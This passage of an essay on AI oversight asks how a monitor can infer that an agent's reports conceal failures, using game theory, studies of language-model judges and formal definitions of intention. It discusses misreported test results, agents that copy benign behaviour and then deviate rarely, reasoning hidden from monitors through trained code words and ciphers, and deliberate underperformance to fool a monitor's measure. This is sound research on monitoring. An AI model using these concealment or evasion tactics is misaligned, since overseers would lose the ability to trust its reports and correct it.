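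Wu and colleagues also gave two models a reason to deceive by adding that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed. This pushed ρ towards fabrication but hardly changed δ. If δ measured how often a model knowingly says something false to serve an aim, supplying an aim should have raised it. The models also never stated an intention to deceive in the reasoning the researchers examined, though a model could have one without writing it down.

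An overseer would want to know that the model's errors are one-sided. But a preference for complete chains is a bias in how the model answers. It would show intent only if the model gave the false answer to achieve some effect, and the experiment gives little reason to think it did.

### Language models as listeners

A monitor that compares a statement with its alternatives also has to be good at judging what other speakers should have said. A model that can say the right thing itself won't necessarily judge others well. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models both as speakers producing suitable responses and as listeners judging responses.

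The most relevant of the three tasks involved pairs of words such as "a" and "the". "A sun" sounds odd because the speaker could have said "the sun", so the listener has to compare the two. Many models were much better at judging such sentences than at completing them, but the two strongest, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were better at completing them. Both always chose the right word, while their accuracy as judges was 14 and 18 percentage points lower, respectively. GPT-4o chose the right word on only 64% of the items it had judged correctly, but on all of the items it had judged incorrectly.

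Another task used questions that contained a false assumption. Mistral-7B challenged the assumption only 2% of the time in one set of questions, but it correctly judged whether a response had done so over 30% of the time. The third task, on logical deduction, gave mixed results, and some models failed to answer in the required format. Sieker and Zarrieß used one wording for each task and did not test implicature, which the login report depends on. Even so, their results are a good reason to test a monitor as a judge rather than assume that a model that writes candid reports will recognise an evasive one.

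A monitor may also notice that a speaker is unreliable and do nothing about it. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models build structures out of coloured blocks on instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number. The builder could always fill Pia's gaps by copying the previous structure, but this failed with Lisa in eight of twelve cases. The builder saw the intended structure after each attempt, so it could learn this difference between the speakers.

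All three models reported less confidence in Lisa's incomplete instructions than in Pia's. On a four-point scale, the difference was 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Their confidence in Lisa's complete instructions didn't fall. They had apparently learned to doubt what she implied while still trusting what she said, as a monitor should when a speaker is truthful but misleading.

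In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question deducted 5. Relying on the usual inference earns 10 points with Pia but loses 3.3 on average with Lisa, while asking earns a net 5 with either. A builder who had worked out the difference between Pia and Lisa would ask Lisa about all twelve incomplete instructions and Pia about none.

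| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 showed the most doubt about Lisa in its ratings but never asked her a question. The other two models questioned Lisa and Pia at nearly the same rate. In an earlier version of the experiment, people who asked any questions did so more often with Lisa (37.1% of trials) than with Pia (27.5%), even though nobody answered. This comparison favours people somewhat because it leaves out the half of the sample who asked nothing.

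### When the speaker has a motive

*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) defines *vigilance* as adjusting how much one believes a statement according to the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. It interprets sycophancy and compliance with ill-motivated instructions as failures of vigilance in language models. That is possible, but a sycophantic model might recognise that the user is biased and agree anyway. A monitor made from such a model would fail because of its tendency to agree rather than a lack of vigilance, so telling it about the agent's motives might not help.

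The Stick Contest showed that people can be vigilant about true evidence, but its judges knew what each contestant stood to gain. People reading a chatbot's answer often don't know what it is trying to achieve. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings for these readers. One warning said that language models may present information selectively, and another added which side the model had instructions to argue for. The general warning alone gives readers a reason to trust everything less, including balanced answers, while readers who also know the side can discount the arguments for it and keep the rest.

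### Accusing an honest agent

A monitor that looks for omissions will find many innocent ones. When Bila and colleagues asked their models to compare the two speakers, the models described Lisa as leaving out information more often than Pia, although both did so equally often. The models had detected that Lisa's instructions led to more mistakes, but wrongly attributed this to more frequent omissions.

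Omissions also come from ignorance or oversight. On chains of 80 people, Qwen3-30B-A3B mentioned about 95% of the names in its reasoning when it correctly found that a chain was complete, but only 72% when it wrongly said that the chain was broken. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, citing a case in which the model claimed to have checked all possible paths. A simpler explanation is that it lost track of some names in a long list without realising it. DECOR can't distinguish concealment from oversight, because it treats everything in the context as something the system knew and could have mentioned.

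Brevity is just as hard to tell from evasion, even for people. Cai and colleagues' expert annotators agreed on 92% of responses overall but on only 78% of those about education, where they struggled to tell strategic vagueness from the simplification that teaching requires. DECOR was also least accurate on education. In a case about a celebrity's break from work, it flagged a phrase about focusing on "personal well-being" as a false hint of illness, although the annotators considered the response honest.

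As with the login reports, the share of accusations that are false depends on how rare deception is. If DECOR's scores for honest and deceptive responses follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.935 means that a threshold that catches 90% of the deceptive responses would also flag about 20% of the honest ones. On a benchmark where nearly half the responses are deceptive, most of the flagged responses would be deceptive. If only 5% were deceptive, about four in five of the flagged responses would be honest.

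A monitor can reduce the harm by judging whether a report would mislead its reader separately from whether the agent meant it to. If the report would mislead, that is enough reason to send it back with a question, such as "Did any other tests fail?" An agent that was merely brief can easily answer, and one that hadn't looked can check. An agent that wants to hide the failures must either admit them or write something false, which a literal check against the log can catch. This works only if the monitor knows what to ask. The salesperson who recommended product A had already disclosed the relevant fact, and would have given another true answer to a further question about the product.

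## What should a reader conclude when the sender chooses strategically?

A monitor that asks about every omission gives agents a reason to write their reports differently. An agent that can predict the monitor's reaction can word its report accordingly, and the monitor has to allow for this when reading it.

Game theorists study this problem as a *sender-receiver game*. The sender's *type* is what it knows and the receiver doesn't, such as how well the sender's work went or what it wants. The sender chooses a message, the receiver reads it and acts, and both care about the action. In *equilibrium*, neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy, and the receiver interprets messages using Bayes' rule.

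The likelihoods in Bayes' rule depend on the sender's strategy, meaning what each type of sender would send. "All the tests pass" is proof of good work if only agents with passing tests write it, but worthless if every agent does. In the backup example, the overseer had to assume a selection rule. Here the sender picks the rule, knowing the receiver will try to infer it.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two families. In one, senders can say anything and nobody can check it. In the other, senders can withhold information but can't lie.

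### Cheap talk

A message is *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and the sender could send it whatever the truth was. In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) points out that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the sender's messages don't depend on what it knows, so the receiver ignores them. Because the receiver ignores them, the sender has no reason to make them informative.

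A sender's uncheckable statements can inform the reader only if the two share some interest. Suppose an agent wants the overseer to accept its work however bad it is, and the overseer can only accept or reject. If some uncheckable sentence made acceptance more likely, agents with bad work would write it too, so the overseer could not learn from it whether the work is good.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies senders whose interests partly agree with the receiver's. Suppose an agent knows what fraction of a long task it has finished, with every fraction equally likely. The overseer wants an accurate estimate of that fraction, but the agent wants the estimate to be five percentage points too high. If the overseer believed the agent's figures, the agent would add five points. If the overseer then subtracted five, the agent would add ten, and so on. The agent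 therefore can't credibly report an exact figure, though it can credibly report a rough one.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist and corrected them. The theorem itself was right.) A sender exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages. If both players' losses grow with the square of the error, Wolitzky shows that the boundaries θ satisfy

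θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

where b is the sender's bias. Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of five points, the most informative equilibrium has three messages, which amount to "below 13%", "13% to 47%" and "above 47%". With a bias of ten points there are only two, "below 30%" and "above 30%". Once the bias reaches 25 points, only babbling is left.

Reports are vaguest when the agent claims to have done the most, which is also when the overseer has most reason to suspect exaggeration. They are more precise when the agent admits to having done very little, because an agent that wants only a slightly higher estimate doesn't want to be mistaken for one that has nearly finished.

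An agent can also have reason to report honestly if it can't exaggerate by just a little. Suppose the task has four equal stages, and the agent has finished none, one, two or three of them. If the agent wants the estimate to be five points above the truth, it reports honestly, because claiming an extra stage would raise the estimate by 25 points. In Wolitzky's example this bias is 3/16, or about 19 points, and honest reporting fails. An agent that has finished nothing would rather claim one stage, which puts the estimate about 6 points above the one it prefers, than tell the truth, which puts it about 19 points below.

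Even a sender that always wants the same outcome can sometimes say something useful if there is more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell one and doesn't care which. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as is the value of buying nothing. The seller can't credibly say that both goods are excellent, but she can credibly say which is better, because she would gain nothing by lying about it. Her comparison raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, an overseer might learn more by asking an agent which part of its work is weakest than by asking whether the work is good. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine the seller's recommendation.

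### When the sender can stay silent but not lie

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) started the work on senders who can withhold information but can't lie. A company under strict advertising laws is in this position, and so is an agent whose overseer checks every claim against a log.

Suppose the sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. It can show the number to the receiver or stay silent. The receiver wants to guess the number correctly, and the sender wants the guess to be as high as possible.

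1. If silence told the receiver nothing, the receiver would guess 3, the average. A sender with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing it.
2. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a sender with a 3 would show it.
3. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a sender with a 2 would show it.
4. Only a sender with a 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the receiver should guess 1 after silence.

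Economists call this *unravelling*. Each sender that discloses makes silence look worse for the rest, until the receiver assumes the worst of anyone who says nothing. Senders therefore disclose out of self-interest, without any rule requiring it, and the receiver learns every number even though sender and receiver want different things.

Unravelling is not reliable in markets, where voluntary disclosure is far from complete. Many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until the law required it, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well. An overseer may therefore need to do more than make claims checkable and treat every gap in a report as the worst possible news.

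### A sender that may have nothing to disclose

The argument assumes the receiver knows the sender has seen the number. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops this assumption by considering company managers who may or may not have received news that affects their firm's value. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager has no news or bad news, so a manager can hide bad news by staying silent.

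The secret-number game shows how much this matters. In the table, the receiver guesses the average number among silent senders, counting senders who saw no number as 3.

| Chance that the sender saw no number | Numbers a sender withholds | Receiver's guess after silence | Share of silent senders who are hiding a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 20% | 1 and 2 | 2.1 | 62% |
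| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.6 | 29% |

At 50%, the unravelling stops after its second step. A sender with a 2 stays silent because the receiver will guess 2.6, which is better for the sender than the truth. A receiver who assumed the worst would be wrong about most silent senders, who have nothing to hide. But silence is still informative, because nearly three in ten silent senders are hiding something.

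An agent's silence about the payment tests is weaker evidence that they failed if the agent might never have run them. The overseer can restore the stronger inference by making sure the agent knows the results, for example by having separate software run every test and report back to the agent. Otherwise the agent may prefer not to run the tests. Economists have noticed that sellers sometimes avoid collecting data on their own products for a similar reason, so that nobody can later ask them to disclose it.

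### What people conclude from silence

Such excuses make it hard to tell from markets whether receivers reason as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with the secret-number game. The sender always saw the number and could only report it truthfully or skip, and the receiver knew this. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess.

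The 324 participants played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Participants in one group kept the same role throughout and got no feedback on the results. Those in a second group also got no feedback but switched randomly between roles. Those in a third switched roles and, after each round, learned the secret number, the guess and their own payoff.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
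|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

(These figures are from the 2018 revision of Jin and colleagues' working paper.)

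Senders with high numbers nearly always disclosed them, as the theory predicts. But senders with a 2 hid it more than half the time, although the theory predicts that they would always report it. Without feedback, receivers guessed more than 2.2 on average when the sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 did better by keeping quiet. Senders' estimates of what receivers would guess were accurate on average.

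Receivers made the mistake. After the last round, those without feedback estimated that senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was over 42%. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s, so they thought the unreported numbers were higher than they were. Playing as senders didn't correct this, although they withheld 2s themselves in that role.

Jin and colleagues tested whether receivers were simply careless by offering ten times the payoff for one more decision. Receivers still fell short of the best available expected payoff by about 9%, much as before. Some misjudged even the numbers that senders showed them, which suggests confusion or a wish to be generous. But when Jin and colleagues used guesses about disclosed numbers to estimate how common confusion and generosity were, the two explained little of the overguessing after silence. A model that added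 naivety about silence fitted far better. Most individuals seemed to be either entirely naive or not naive at all, so the averages describe few of them well.

Feedback slowly improved receivers' guesses. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers without feedback who kept the same role still guessed 2.18, when the true average was 1.59. Jin and colleagues also showed participants a table of how often senders had reported each number, but guesses didn't improve over the next five rounds. Five rounds gave participants little time to use the table, but it contained all the information needed to work out the average hidden number.

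In the Stick Contest, most people expected a contestant to show their strongest evidence, so they discounted a weak stick. Receivers in the secret-number game had no stick to judge, which may be why so many of them were not suspicious enough.

The theory's answer, to always guess 1 after silence, would also have been wrong here. It would have been further from the average hidden number than the receivers' actual guesses were. The right conclusion depended on what these senders did rather than on what perfectly rational senders would have done. An overseer can learn what its agents do by occasionally checking what the silent ones left out. Jin and colleagues' receivers learned from this kind of feedback on individual cases.

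### Reading an unexpected message

A reader can use Bayes' rule to interpret a message only if some type of sender might send it, because otherwise every likelihood is zero. For messages that no type was supposed to send, Cho and Kreps proposed the *intuitive criterion* in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Under this criterion, the reader considers which types could possibly gain from sending the message.

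In their best-known example, a stranger is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise. He orders beer or quiche for breakfast, and a bully who sees the order decides whether to fight him. The bully wants to fight him only if he is weak. Strong strangers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. A stranger gets 1 point for his favourite breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight.

| What happens | Points for a strong stranger | Points for a weak stranger |
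|---|---|---|
| Beer, no fight | 3 | 2 |
| Quiche, no fight | 2 | 3 |
| Beer, fight | 1 | 0 |
| Quiche, fight | 0 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, everyone orders quiche. The bully leaves quiche eaters alone because 90% of them are strong, but he would assume that anyone who ordered beer was weak and fight them. This belief is odd, but nobody orders beer, so nothing contradicts it.

Cho and Kreps rule the belief out. A weak stranger gets 3 points from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer, while a strong stranger gets 2 from quiche and could get 3 from beer. Only a strong stranger could gain by ordering beer, so the bully should take a beer drinker to be strong and leave him alone. Strong strangers would then order beer, so everyone ordering quiche is no longer an equilibrium. The equilibrium in which everyone orders beer passes the same test.

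If an agent unexpectedly offers its full log, and the log would expose a concealing agent but help a candid one, a monitor could use this reasoning to treat the offer as evidence of candour. But in cheap talk the criterion rules nothing out, because a receiver can take any unfamiliar message to mean the same thing as a familiar one.

Cho and Kreps report an objection by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who thought the argument should be carried further. Once the strong switch to beer, only the weak still eat quiche, so the bully should fight quiche eaters. The weak would then order beer too, for 2 points instead of 1, and beer would no longer prove strength. In this game the strong are still better off, because most beer drinkers are strong and the bully leaves them all alone. Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, in *Belief-Based Refinements in Signalling Games* (1993), showed that the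 problem can be serious in other games. When workers can prove their ability only through costly education, the criterion predicts that able workers will get it even if hardly anyone lacks ability and everyone would be better off if no one did.

The criterion assumes that an unexpected message is deliberate, but a language model samples its words partly at random and sometimes produces odd ones for no purpose. Applying the criterion also requires knowing what each type of agent stands to gain, which is much of what the monitor is trying to find out.

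### Why the available arguments matter

When a debater has several true arguments but time for only one, the audience can draw conclusions from which one the debater chooses. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein asked people to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just proved that it got worse in Bangkok. The speaker can prove that it improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to mention only one. People most often chose Manila. Each city is equally good evidence about capitals in general, but an audience that hears Brussels in reply to Bangkok may suspect that the speaker had no example of improvement in Asia.

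Glazer and Rubinstein showed that a listener can be right to draw conclusions from what a speaker could have said instead. In their model, five separate points each favour one of two sides, and the side with more points ought to win. The listener can't see the points. The first debater proves one that favours their side, and the second may prove one in reply. If the listener accepted any such reply, the second debater would win whenever at least one point favoured them, and the listener would decide wrongly in 15 of the 32 possible cases. The best rule for the listener accepts only certain replies.

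| Point the first debater proves | Replies that win the debate for the second debater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

With this rule the listener is wrong in only 3 of the 32 cases. Suppose the first debater proves point 1 and the second replies by proving point 3. The first debater wins, even though each has proved one point, because an opponent who could have proved point 2 would have done so. The order can matter too, since the second speaker wins when the points are 4 and 5, which answer each other, but the first speaker wins when they are 1 and 3, which don't.

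The inference works because both debaters know in advance which replies will count. If an overseer asks about the payment tests and the agent replies that the login tests pass, the overseer can reasonably suspect that the payment tests failed, provided the agent knew that only a reply about payments would count. Without that shared expectation, the agent may simply have misunderstood the question.

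### Copying a benign sender

A badly motivated sender can defeat all these inferences by sending exactly what a benign sender would. Game theorists call this *pooling*. If both kinds of sender produce the same outputs with the same probabilities in every situation, the total variation distance between their output distributions is zero, so no monitor can use those outputs to distinguish them better than chance.

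Pooling has a price. An agent that wants to leave a security hole in the login page can't do so while writing only the code that a benign agent would write. It has to give up every aim that required a different output. The total variation distance, TV, limits what the agent can achieve as well as what the monitor can detect:

extra expected harm ≤ H × TV

H is the difference in harm between the worst and best possible outputs. If TV is 0.02, even an ideal monitor that reads one output has a balanced accuracy of only 51%, but the agent's bad motive adds at most 2% of H to the expected harm of that output. This is reassuring if the worst output is a badly formatted file, but if the worst output causes the loss of every customer record, an agent could do serious damage by deviating in one run out of fifty.

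An agent may also pool only until deviating becomes worthwhile. It could write flawless code for a year and then act differently on the one day it has access to the payment system. The inequality applies to each situation separately, so a TV of zero in ordinary work does not limit what the agent does that day.

The argument also requires the monitor to have access to every fact that makes an output harmful. A monitor without information about the confidential interview could not identify the scheduling agent's choice of slot as a leak.

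### The steganographic gap

*Steganography* is the practice of hiding information in an innocent-looking message. Traditional methods detect it by comparing a suspicious message with ordinary ones. This is difficult with a language model's reasoning, because nobody has a collection of reasoning known to be free of hidden content, and normal reasoning varies a lot between models.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare readers instead of messages. If a text contains something hidden, it should help a reader who can decode it more than one who can't. Their method gives both readers the same task, with and without the text, and measures how much the text improves each one's score:

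usefulness to a reader = best expected score with the text − best expected score without it

The *steganographic gap* is a text's usefulness to a reader who can decode it minus its usefulness to a trusted comparison reader who can't. The normalised gap is this difference divided by the text's usefulness to the first reader. If a text raises the first reader's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the comparison reader's from 40% to 50%, the gap is 40 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.8, so the comparison reader misses four fifths of the benefit that the first reader gets.

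When a model hides reasoning from a monitor, it is both the sender and the reader who can decode the text. Current models have only limited ability to do this, so Anwar and colleagues induced it by training models to use private code words while tracking a series of coin flips. For the model with the most code words, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the comparison reader knew none of them and 0.29 when it knew some. When two copies of the same model read the text, the gap was close to zero, as it should be.

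In another test, GPT-4.1 was trained to write its reasoning in a cipher. The gap grew with more training examples. The gap was smaller when the comparison reader was another version of GPT-4.1 than when the reader was based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because related models can partly decode each other's text. So newer monitors are not always better for this purpose.

The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some reasoning but left the numbers readable. The comparison reader could still use the reasoning to solve problems, so the gap for that task was near zero, but the gap for spotting remarks about being in a test was large. An overseer who measured only the gap for solving problems would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

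A text can be harmful even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on biased loan decisions that rejected all English applicants and accepted all Welsh ones, and penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone. Any capable reader could pick up the tone, so an untrained model could predict the decisions from these summaries as well as the trained one, with an accuracy of about 88%, and there was no positive gap.

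The measure can also help an overseer recover information hidden in a text. When the comparison reader had more time to reason, it worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. Anwar and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite the encoded reasoning so that the comparison reader could use it. This nearly eliminated the gap without making the text less useful to the original model.

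These experiments used codes that the researchers had planted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning.

If a model hid its reasoning, it might avoid detection by deliberately doing badly on the task, which would make the text look less useful to it than it is. The method would also miss information that the model used only after the test had ended. A large gap can also arise without any attempt to hide something, because a weak comparison reader may fail to follow difficult reasoning. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several comparison readers of different ability. If the gap persists with the strongest, a difference in ability is less likely to explain it, but the gap still measures only who can use the text, not why the model wrote it that way.

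## How is intention defined by comparison with alternatives?

In *Contrastive Statements* (1972), the philosopher Fred Dretske described a man named Clyde who will come into an inheritance only if he marries. He marries Bertha, an archaeologist who is away for most of the year. The inheritance explains why Clyde married Bertha instead of staying single, but not why he married her instead of someone else, because any wife would have secured it. Her long absences might explain why he chose her.

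Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. For example, his taste for contemporary plays can explain why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, even if it can't explain why he went to the theatre at all.

A monitor's question about the login report has the same form. The agent's wish to finish the task may explain why it wrote a report instead of stopping, but not why it wrote "The login tests pass" instead of a report that mentioned the other failures, since either report would have finished the task. To explain that choice, the monitor has to identify something that favoured leaving the failures out. Formal definitions of intention make this comparison by calculation.

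### Securing the outcome in advance

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one such definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under their definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have suited it at least as well had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

To state this exactly, let a be the agent's action and REF(a) the *reference set*, the alternatives with which one compares it. EU is *expected utility*, the agent's average payoff, weighted by how probable it thinks each result is. The agent intends to affect an outcome O if O belongs to some set of outcomes S such that, for at least one alternative a′ in REF(a),

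EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with S fixed as a would leave it)

and no smaller set taken from S satisfies the inequality.

In an example with invented payoffs, two agents both write the bare login report. The first values acceptance of its work at 10 points and a complete report at 1 point, and it knows that the overseer will reject the work if the report mentions the failures. The second values only brevity, at 1 point.

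| | Bare report | Fuller report | Fuller report, with acceptance secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants acceptance | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Agent that wants to be brief | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If its work were sure to be accepted either way, the first agent would prefer to write the fuller report, so it left out the failures in order to get its work accepted. The second agent would still write the bare report, so it did not leave out the failures for that reason.

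The definition refers to a set of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 points to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 4. If she were sure of getting one benefit without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 3, and she would still donate. If she were sure of two, keeping it would be worth 6, so she would not donate. Any two benefits therefore satisfy the inequality, and since each benefit belongs to such a pair, she intends all three.

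Donating also signs Alice up for a newsletter that she doesn't care about. The inequality would still hold if the newsletter were added to a pair of benefits, but the pair satisfies it without the newsletter, so the requirement that S be as small as possible excludes the newsletter.

An earlier definition, by Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), removes an outcome instead of securing it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) restates the definition as follows: an agent intends an outcome if its best policy would change if that outcome were impossible. This test considers outcomes one at a time, which gives the wrong result for Alice. Without the tax deduction, the other two benefits would still be worth 6 points, so she would still donate. She would also donate if either of the other benefits were removed instead, so she intends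 none of the three under this test.

A monitor can use either idea in an altered run. The line saying that the overseer has read the full log removes concealment as a possible outcome, while a line saying that the overseer has already accepted the work would secure acceptance.

### Intentions behind a policy

Intending to affect an outcome is less specific than intending a particular result. A surgical robot that operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but that alone doesn't determine which result it intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that the result be possible given the action and that no other possible result be better for the agent. As Ashton notes, they admit that requiring the best result is extreme in some situations, since people often aim for one that is good enough.

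Ward and colleagues drop the requirement and extend the definition to policies. They use the term *setting* for one complete way in which matters of chance could turn out. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if that outcome belongs to some set Y, and that setting to the settings W in which one fixes it, such that

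EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed in the settings W as π would leave it)

and no smaller choice of outcomes or settings satisfies the inequality.

The running example is a system that recommends videos. Half the users like comedy and half like drama, and the system has access to each user's preference. Users watch videos that match their taste, and they watch addictive content regardless of taste. In the original example, the system's only reward is 1 point if the user watches. To separate two possible reasons for showing addictive content, suppose instead that the system gets 10 points for a view and 2 more from a sponsor whenever it shows addictive content.

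| Policy | Average score | With viewing secured | With the sponsor's payment secured | With both secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everyone addictive content | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Match the user's taste | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Show everyone comedy | 5 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

Suppose the system shows everyone addictive content. It does this rather than match each user's taste because of the sponsor's payment, since matching would be just as good if the payment were guaranteed. When the alternative is showing everyone comedy, the system intends both the payment and the viewing, because guaranteeing only one of them would not make comedy just as good. The viewing needs to be guaranteed only for users who like drama, because the others would have watched the comedy.

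As with Clyde's marriage, the reason depends on the comparison. The definition counts an outcome as intended if comparison with at least one alternative in the reference set shows that the outcome was a reason for the system's choice. If the matching policy were the only alternative, an observer would conclude that the system was not trying to get anyone to watch. Without the sponsor, matching would score as well as addictive content even with no outcome secured, so the system would have no reason of this kind to choose one over the other.

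Ward and colleagues also consider users who sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which the system can't influence. If this earns the system 50 points, then under the best-result condition it intends only the sleeping users' viewing, because nothing else earns as many points. Ward and colleagues' definition gives a more sensible answer. The sleeping users would have "watched" under any policy, so the system doesn't need to secure their viewing and intends only the viewing it brings about.

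They prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, this means the outcome would not have happened without the decision. An agent therefore can't intend an outcome that it believes it can't influence.

The agent's own model matters because it may be wrong. In a much-discussed case that Ward and colleagues retell, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

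*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to causal games, which are causal models with more than one decision-maker. In its example, a patrolling robot obstructs another robot. Under the adapted definition, the first robot doesn't intend the obstruction, because it would have no incentive to patrol if its own payoff were guaranteed. This result is less informative than it seems, since any agent that maximises its payoff would be indifferent once the payoff was certain. To learn why the robot patrols, one would have to guarantee events in the world instead of its payoff.

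Hammond and colleagues' model describes a game that all the players understand, whereas Ward and colleagues describe one agent's beliefs. Hammond and colleagues suggest that their approach may suit an arbiter or a system's designer. But an arbiter who used it to judge Louis would have to assume that Louis knew who the pedestrian was.

They apply the definition while holding the players' policies fixed, and mention an extension in which the other players learn of a policy change and respond. For example, if an agent began to mention every failure, an overseer who knew this would start to treat its silence as good news. The value to the agent of mentioning every failure therefore depends on whether one includes the overseer's response.

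### Reading intentions off behaviour

All these definitions require the agent's payoffs, which a monitor rarely knows. Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version, which replaces the inequality with an observation of whether the agent changes its policy when someone guarantees the outcome. They apply it to an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end in the same situation, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

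Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on payoffs under two assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy after every possible change to its environment, and it must prefer one policy to another only if the first is strictly better.

The second assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent omits failures from its report so that the report will be accepted, and doesn't otherwise care whether the report is complete. If acceptance were guaranteed, the agent would have no reason to prefer either version and might well omit the failures again. The unchanged report would then wrongly suggest that the agent hadn't omitted them to win acceptance.

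Some of Ward and colleagues' demonstrations with GPT-4 show that a changed report can mislead too. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. We would expect this change if the first answer was meant to get the user medical help.

In another demonstration, the model was instructed to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple, but dropped the hints if the user had already mentioned a banana. It also treated a means to this outcome as a goal. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana".

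In the last demonstration, which went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The user's knowledge was fixed and the model changed its policy, so by the behavioural definition it had intended to teach the user to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. The model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it is in the position of Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either interpretation, the added sentence secured an outcome and also drew attention to what the request was about. The sentence about the ambulance could also have had a side effect, such as making the user seem more careful. A monitor that alters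 a run to secure one effect has to check what else the model could infer from the alteration.

### Comparing how often an agent reaches a goal

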